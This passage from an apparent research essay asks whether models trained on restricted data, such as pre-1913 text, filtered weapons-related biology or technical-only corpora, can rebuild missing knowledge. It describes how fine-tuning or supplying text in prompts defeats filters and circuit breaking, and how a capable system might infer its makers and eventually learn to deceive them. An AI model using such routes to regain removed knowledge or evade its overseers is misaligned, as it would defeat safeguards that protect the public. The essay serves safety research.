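Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of nine of the 1,025 later events. But talkie failed on nearly half of the events that its training text should have covered, and the other models failed on most of them. A model's failure on a later event is therefore poor evidence that the event is absent from its training text. The weakest model seems to show the least knowledge of later events at least partly because it recalls the least overall. A stronger model trained on the same text would probably recall more of what the filter missed.

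Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series of publications. The library catalogue dated these volumes by the year their series began, so a volume from the 1960s could carry a date before 1913. The researchers expect this kind of problem to get worse as the corpora grow.

### The 1911 test

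If a model's training data contains nothing from after a given year, researchers can test whether the model can make a discovery that people made soon afterwards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested such a test for artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as 张 reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Developers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915.

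In the closest attempt so far, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a very small model, Machina Mirabilis (listed by Luo and colleagues as GPT-1900), on text from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* puts the training corpus at about 22 billion tokens, less than a tenth of talkie's. Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity.

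According to 张, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers merely sounded like the physics of the time. Its failure is weak evidence about stronger models, since it could give correct information about only 13.5% of well-known events from before its cutoff. The one good answer is also weak evidence of the model's ability, because people who knew the right answer picked it out from many failures.

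In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models of any size cannot pass such a test. Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by generalising from data, and he could not have deduced it because he did not yet have the new premises. He therefore needed abduction, a leap to a new explanation, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for this. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly derive the consequences if given Einstein's premises.

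The argument shows that general relativity required more than finding patterns in measurements, but it is harder to show that a language model can only find patterns. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. There have since been further cases in mathematics, so a blanket claim that models can't come up with new ideas looks doubtful. However, all of these models could draw on the existing literature, and none had to propose new laws of nature.

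Mullainathan has also tested more directly whether a model can infer a law from observations. He and his colleagues gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it inferred a different, incorrect law for each system instead of a single law for all of them.

A convincing version of the 1911 test may be impossible to run with a model as capable as today's best. Levine and colleagues estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, which they think would be enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. But DeepSeek trained its latest models on more than 30 trillion tokens, and only some of the historical text dates from 1911 or earlier. The talkie team planned to release a larger successor, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have come out yet.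 Such a model might fail the test simply because it had too little text to become good at physics. A success would need a very careful search for leaks, because a single stray page about relativity could reveal the answer.

### Cheaper tests of discovery

Researchers could instead disguise a past discovery and test an ordinary model on it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter open model this way on five scientific disputes, two of them invented. In each, the model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with neutral labels in their place, so it seems to have been remembering the history instead of judging the explanations.

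Even with the names disguised, the model was right in all 12 trials on the dispute between Einstein and Lorentz, but only 35% of the time on the other four disputes. It may have recognised relativity from the structure of the problem. If so, changing names is not enough to hide a famous discovery from a model that has read about it, and testing a model that has never read about it is still more reliable.

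Another way is to use discoveries people made after an ordinary model's training ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. An answer counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a later finding. When they increased the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training set, the models consistently made more discoveries.

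Their explanation uses an old statistical rule. Suppose each of 1,000 documents states one fact, and 200 of those facts appear only once. The chance that the next document will state a fact not yet seen is then about 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, because many one-off facts are a sign that many more remain unseen. A well-calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Some will be true and others false. If a plausible new statement has a chance of at most β of being true, then, ignoring small error terms,

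probability of stating a new truth ≤ β × share of one-off facts.

With β at one half, this is at most 10%, and the model would make at least one false statement for every new truth. The formula limits how often a model finds some new truth, but not whether it can find a particular one. It suggests that a model trained without a subject will make some correct guesses about it, mixed with wrong ones that are just as plausible.

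### Removing hazardous biology

LittleLearner and talkie lack so much that it is hard to tell what effect any one omission had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed something much narrower. They wanted to release models whose weights anyone could download without giving people knowledge useful for biological weapons.

The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive topics. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the documents for the main part of pretraining and 9.36% for a final stage that used more carefully chosen text. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

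O'Brien and colleagues trained the models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, and trained a control on the same amount of unfiltered text. They measured what the models lacked with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they made a harder version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

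On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, probably using general tricks for spotting the right option. Outside biology, they showed no measurable loss on tests of 53 school and university subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on papers about the removed topics. The filtered models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with other safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid much of this effect but brought back nothing in the filtered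 models. Circuit breaking had evidently only hidden the knowledge, which the filtered models had never learned.

Three hundred million tokens is about 3,000 times the length of the Kalamang grammar. The slow progress fits the earlier finding that models can train on a text many times without learning to use the facts in it. It also suggests that a few documents that slip past the filter are unlikely to teach a model of this size much.

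Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who had the summary, so the results show that the models could read about the subject, not that they could reason like a specialist. Still, a filtered model with a search engine could get back much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

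LittleLearner gained almost nothing from the text in its prompts, but its tasks were very different from those given to the biology models. The answer to a biology question was a fact stated in the passage, and the filtered model already had the reading skills and general knowledge to find it. To solve a Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner had to carry out a method correctly on new numbers. The biology models also had more parameters and had trained on about six times as much text, which may matter too.

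A restricted model's score can rise a little above chance without the model having recovered any missing fact. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about the removed topics, expecting them to do worse, but the filtered models often did better. The false documents could not have taught them the right answers directly. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the style and vocabulary of biology to guess better.

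### Reconstructing a missing fact

The biology results leave open whether a model could rebuild a deleted fact from scattered hints. The filtered models scored no better than chance, even though their training text still covered a great deal of ordinary science. But many of the questions ask about the results of particular experiments, which the remaining text may not imply. In the City 50337 experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew that the distances were enough to identify Paris.

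None of these projects checked whether the remaining text contained enough information to work out what they had removed. The remaining text comes closest to being sufficient in mathematics, since Grade 8 algebra follows from simpler ideas, but people took many centuries to develop it, so a small model's failure to do the same is hardly surprising. The tests also mostly measured whether a model could solve a problem or recall a fact, not whether it could detect that something was missing from what it had learned.

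The models also had little opportunity to reason. O'Brien and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, so their models wrote out no reasoning, and LittleLearner wrote out only a few hundred characters. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested mostly needed written reasoning to combine separately learned facts, so the tests of filtered models could miss inferences that those models would make if they could write out more reasoning.

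A stronger test would remove one fact from a pretraining corpus, make sure the remaining documents together still implied it, and then let the model reason at length. It would also need models of several sizes, each with a matched control. If the filter took as little compute as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, most of the compute would go to training.

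## Applying the results to AI systems with restricted training data

No one has yet tested directly whether a capable model can rebuild a fact deleted from its training data. The evidence on whether restricting the data would prevent a model from learning about a subject therefore comes from experiments that each cover part of the problem. Which experiments are relevant depends on what the developer leaves out.

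### What the proposals ask for

Kumar and Garrabrant ask researchers to be cautious about designs for highly capable AI that use models of humans, and to put more effort into designs that work well without them. They don't set out a training method, but leaving people out of the training data is one way to pursue such designs.

In Hubinger's version, which he calls STEM AI, developers would train the model only on technical problems and use transparency tools, which examine its internal activity, to check that it never thinks about anything else. Hubinger thinks even the best possible system trained this way would probably have goals that conflict with ours, so its safety depends on it thinking only about the technical problems. Even that may not be enough, because the model could build another model that thinks about other things.

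He thinks such a system could still be very valuable, for instance in protein folding or nanotechnology. But it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people. It might even provide technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build.

*Behaviorist genie*, an AI safety entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, proposes restricting what a system models instead of what it reads. The system would understand objects and technology very well but model minds only in simple, approved ways. It would need a reliable way to tell when it was modelling a person, or even something that people had partly influenced. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety, and thinks that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is already deeply wrong with it.

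Training data can be restricted in two ways. A redacted general model trains on ordinary text with one subject removed, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. A technical-only model trains only on equations, measurements, code and perhaps textbooks.

Redaction works for a narrow subject. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out hazardous biology by removing less than a tenth of its training documents. But removing every document about people, or about what they want and do, would remove nearly all news, fiction, history and law, and most of what remained would be technical. A developer who wants to leave out human beings therefore ends up with something close to a technical-only model, whether they start by removing documents about people or by selecting technical ones.

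### Physics from three webcam frames

On the most pessimistic view, neither design would work for long, because a sufficiently intelligent system could work out almost anything from almost any data. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *That Alien Message* (2008), tells a story to make this seem plausible. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. After 4,194,304 flickers, or about seven weeks, they stop. The pattern turns out to be a picture, and people have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. They eventually work out the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space, and then the senders' psychology. They trick the senders into giving them access to their version of the Internet.

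The people in the story represent an AI, and the slow-witted senders represent us. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that a given amount of data can rule out only so much, but argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

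The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a few frames fit far too many theories. The apple's acceleration could come from a force exerted by the ground, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain it by the attraction between masses, a reasoner has to assume an off-screen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

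A second apple wouldn't help, because the gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by about a nanometre in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect. (The post gives a smaller figure because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A reasoner who saw no attraction between the apples would have some reason to think that masses don't attract each other. As a final objection, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

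Commenters on the post replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a reasoner who knows enough mathematics. If so, data that fit both theories would be no reason to prefer Newton's. titotal answered that relativity seemed natural to Einstein because he already had the laws of electromagnetism and the experiments behind them, none of which appear in three frames.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky makes a reasonable case that a superintelligence would have the right theory among its candidates, while titotal shows that the frames would give it little reason to choose that theory. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal. After years of study, two theories of the first picture survive, one about five-dimensional space and the other about a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. A whole planet of scientists had not managed to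 eliminate the grid theory by thinking, but the first 128 bits of the second picture eliminate it.

The people in the story also have advantages that a restricted system would lack. They already understand minds and evolution, and the pictures show the senders moving objects around and trying to teach the word "rock". However, as titotal concedes, no real AI would have to work from two or three frames.

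How far either argument applies to a restricted system depends on four things:

1. whether the remaining data single out the missing answer
2. whether the model already has the concepts it needs
3. whether training rewards it for finding the answer
4. how much it can reason, and what it can read, when people use it.

### What a physics dataset gives away

A redacted general model can infer a removed fact only if the remaining data single it out. A general principle of chemistry may follow from other principles, while the result of one unusual experiment may leave no trace elsewhere. A technical-only model lacks material about people, but people have left traces in almost every table of numbers.

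In *Alternate POV*, a comment thread about Yudkowsky's story, one reader noticed a trace of this kind. The flickers are 1.005 seconds apart, and the reader asks for more digits to work out how many fingers the aliens have. The interval might be a round number in the aliens' own units and number base, and the base might match the number of fingers they have. Four digits are too few to work this out, because someone who compared the interval with ten natural timescales, in every base from 2 to 20, would have about a 10% chance of an accidental match with a power of the base. The factor of 256 doesn't identify the base either, because 256 is a round number in bases 2, 4 and 16.

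Suppose a model trains on a large collection of human laboratory measurements, with no text except the symbols for units. Twenty of the experiments record the weights used to the nearest gram, and all 20 are multiples of 10 grams. If multiples of 10 were no more likely than other weights, the chance of this would be 1 in 10²⁰. The data therefore give the model very strong evidence that whatever chose the weights favours multiples of ten. This suggests that the makers count in tens and perhaps have ten fingers, but it doesn't settle either point, and the two don't always go together, since the Babylonians had ten fingers but counted in sixties.

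Units are harder to interpret. If the data include the size of the Earth, the model can calculate that the distance from the pole to the equator is 10,002 km, within 0.02% of ten million metres. A randomly chosen unit would come that close to some power of ten only about once in 6,000 times, so the makers probably based the metre on their planet (as French scientists did in the 1790s). But a pendulum that takes one second to swing each way is 99.4 cm long, which suggests that they used a pendulum. A match as close as the pendulum's happens by chance about once in 180 times, so a model that checked a few hundred possible matches would typically find one or two. The planet is therefore the more likely basis, but the model couldn't be certain of it.

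The times of the measurements may reveal more about how the makers live. Suppose the readings stop for two days in every seven. The closest astronomical cycle is a quarter of the lunar month, or 7.4 days, and the gaps would be half a cycle out of step with it after about nine weeks. A few months of data would therefore show that the schedule has some cause other than the Moon. The makers might rest on those two days, but an automatic instrument with weekly maintenance would leave the same gaps.

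The dataset's existence is also evidence. A commenter on titotal's post points out that any theory of the pictures also has to explain why something intelligent made them and showed them to the AI. The same applies to an orderly table of experiments, from which a capable reasoner would probably infer that something with goals had produced it.

None of this would help a system manipulate anyone. The nearest thing to psychology in such data might be a series of published measurements of one constant that agree more closely than they should, given their stated errors. Experimenters may have adjusted their work until it matched earlier results, which would reveal a tendency to defer to others, or they may all have used equipment with the same fault. Technical prose reveals much more about people. In a physics textbook, for example, the writer addresses the reader, anticipates misunderstandings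 and explains what a result is good for.

### Whether the model has the concept

A general model trained on redacted data usually already has the concepts it needs, as the model that identified City 50337 did. A model trained only on technical data might first have to form the concept of a person.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (*Nothing from Something*, 2026) tested whether small models could form a concept missing from their training data, the number zero. They trained the models on 10,000 problems with one-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No problem contained the number zero or had it as the answer, although the digit 0 appeared in answers such as 10. They then tested the models on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

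None of the models learned to handle zero, and longer training didn't help. Some had first trained on English text stripped of all mathematical notation. That text presumably still contained words such as "nothing", but the models didn't connect them with the sums. Two open models with a billion parameters, which had to learn new symbols for the digits, also failed.

The researchers then left out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models can fill a gap between things they have learned but have trouble going beyond them. A missing 5 has similar digits on both sides, while a missing 0 has them on only one. Recovering a deleted fact about a pathogen may be more like filling a gap, since the model has learned a great deal of the surrounding biology. For a model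 trained only on measurements, learning about people would be more like going beyond what it has learned.

When only 64 of the 10,000 problems involved zero, the models that had trained on English got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 they got over 90%. Models without English needed about twice as many examples to do as well. If a few examples help as much with other concepts, a few stray pages about people could undo much of a restriction, particularly in a model that has learned English from its textbooks.

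These models had at most a billion parameters and had to answer immediately. People took about 2,400 years to get from the Babylonians' number system to Brahmagupta's formal definition of zero in 628, but they did it without examples from anyone who already had the concept.

### Whether training rewards finding it

The experiment with zero also shows that training can succeed without the missing concept. The models became very accurate on new problems that didn't involve zero, so nothing in their training required them to form it.

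In the City 50337 experiment, every document about the city depended on its location. Representing the city as Paris improved the model's predictions on all of them, so training strongly reinforced that representation. In an ordinary corpus with one fact removed, the hints might amount to a few hundred sentences among trillions of words. Working out the fact would slightly improve the model's predictions of those sentences and no others. A general model trained on such a corpus is therefore more likely to work out the missing fact when someone asks it a question than during training.

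Technical data reward attention to human habits much more often. People who read a dial by eye tend to favour final digits of 0 and 5. Suppose 40% of readings end in one of these, instead of the 20% expected by chance. A model that learns this saves, on average,

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.15 bits per reading,

or about 150,000 bits over a million readings. Training would certainly teach the model this habit. But the model can learn that 0 and 5 are common without representing anyone who reads a dial. It would have more reason to represent a common cause if that helped it predict many habits together, such as the rounding, the weekly gaps and the choice of experiments.

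Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, describes how a restriction on what an AI models could fail. Suppose developers want an AI to predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. Most facts are connected to many others, so the AI might build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role in its predictions. In his mathematical example, an AI that must never know whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid adding up the digits of 333, and perhaps even multiplying 3 by 111.

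A model trained only on technical material could similarly develop a stand-in for people, and its overseers might not recognise it as one. Luo and colleagues could test their 1913 model for leaks because historical events have dates, but there is no comparable list of what a model might infer about its makers. Yudkowsky adds that a restriction may be useful even if it is imperfect, since a system that knows its makers work five days a week is still far from knowing how to deceive them.

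Small errors may also never force a model to form a new concept. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, argues that a theory can accommodate small discrepancies through corrections, and that only an unbounded contradiction requires new axioms. Its example is Max Planck's proposal that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, which did not fit within classical mechanics. The traces of people in a physics dataset are mostly small discrepancies, and a model could treat each of them as an instrument error.

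### What the model can do and read in use

For a redacted general model, whether it can write out its reasoning may be the most important of the four considerations. Such a model usually has the concepts and some of the hints, so its main difficulty is recalling the right hints together. If it can reason for hours, it can try many combinations.

However, more thinking doesn't make up for missing data. Benthall (2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. He concludes that people worried about superintelligence should pay more attention to who can store and access data. This seems too broad, since a system that already has plenty of data might do a lot of harm with better reasoning. But it fits restricted systems well, because their safety depends on what they can't find out.

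Restricted systems also receive new data whenever people use them. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about the missing biology once the relevant text was in its prompt. Every request to a technical-only model is text from a person, and it shows what people want, what they find hard and how they react to mistakes. Developers reveal even more about themselves when they rate the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They could avoid some of this by generating problems automatically and checking the answers with software, as a Go program can learn by playing against itself. That works for Go and parts of mathematics, but it is harder to see how to do it for most engineering.

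### Could a stronger model build the missing concepts?

The best reason for caution is how much models have improved. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring latent facts, but in 2024 *Connecting the Dots* judged that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. By the summer of 2026, a model could work out enough of five little-known languages to match a gold medallist at the linguistics olympiad.

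Models can also pick up some structures that have nothing to do with language. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompt contains a random walk through a set of words, where a hidden layout determines which words can follow each other. The model must then use that layout in another task. GPT-5 and Gemini models did better than open models, especially when the layout was a simple line, but they didn't fully solve the task.

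However, most of the successes rely on concepts that the models had learned from human text, such as plurals, past tenses and Paris. LittleLearner and talkie had less to draw on, and they recovered almost nothing of what their training text left out. A model trained only on technical text would have few or no concepts of people to draw on.

Yudkowsky replies that a strong enough reasoner would build the missing concepts itself. He argues that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional object projected onto a flat surface would still have invented the mathematics of projections and tried it on the alien pictures. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Zeng and colleagues discuss, argued that this kind of learning is impossible because a learner can't state a hypothesis that its existing concepts are too weak to express. The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that learners can get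 around this by using placeholders. In her account, children learn number words before they understand them, and fill in the meaning as they gain experience. A model could perhaps use a placeholder in the same way, to stand for whatever chose the weights and stopped measuring at weekends.

Even restricted training data would include useful material about agents. Control theory describes machines that act to reach a goal, and game theory describes players who try to outguess each other. Biology also covers animals with brains, and a developer who left it out would lose protein folding, one of Hubinger's main examples of what a system trained this way could do. From these subjects, a far stronger model than today's could plausibly form a general idea of an agent and conclude that agents had made its training data, which is as far as the people in Yudkowsky's story had got before they saw any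 tentacles.

The details of human psychology would be harder to infer, because many of them are accidents of history that don't follow from any simple law. A commenter on titotal's post compares this with astronomy. Astronomers can detect a planet from a slight dimming of its star's light, but they can't tell where its islands are or what its inhabitants find beautiful. Similarly, a model trained only on technical material might work out that its makers have goals and limited patience with dull measurements, but still have no idea what would frighten or flatter them. A more intelligent model could consider more possibilities, but it would need observations of people to choose among them. Its first conversations with users would start to provide these observations, and it might need very few if it had already formed the idea of an agent.
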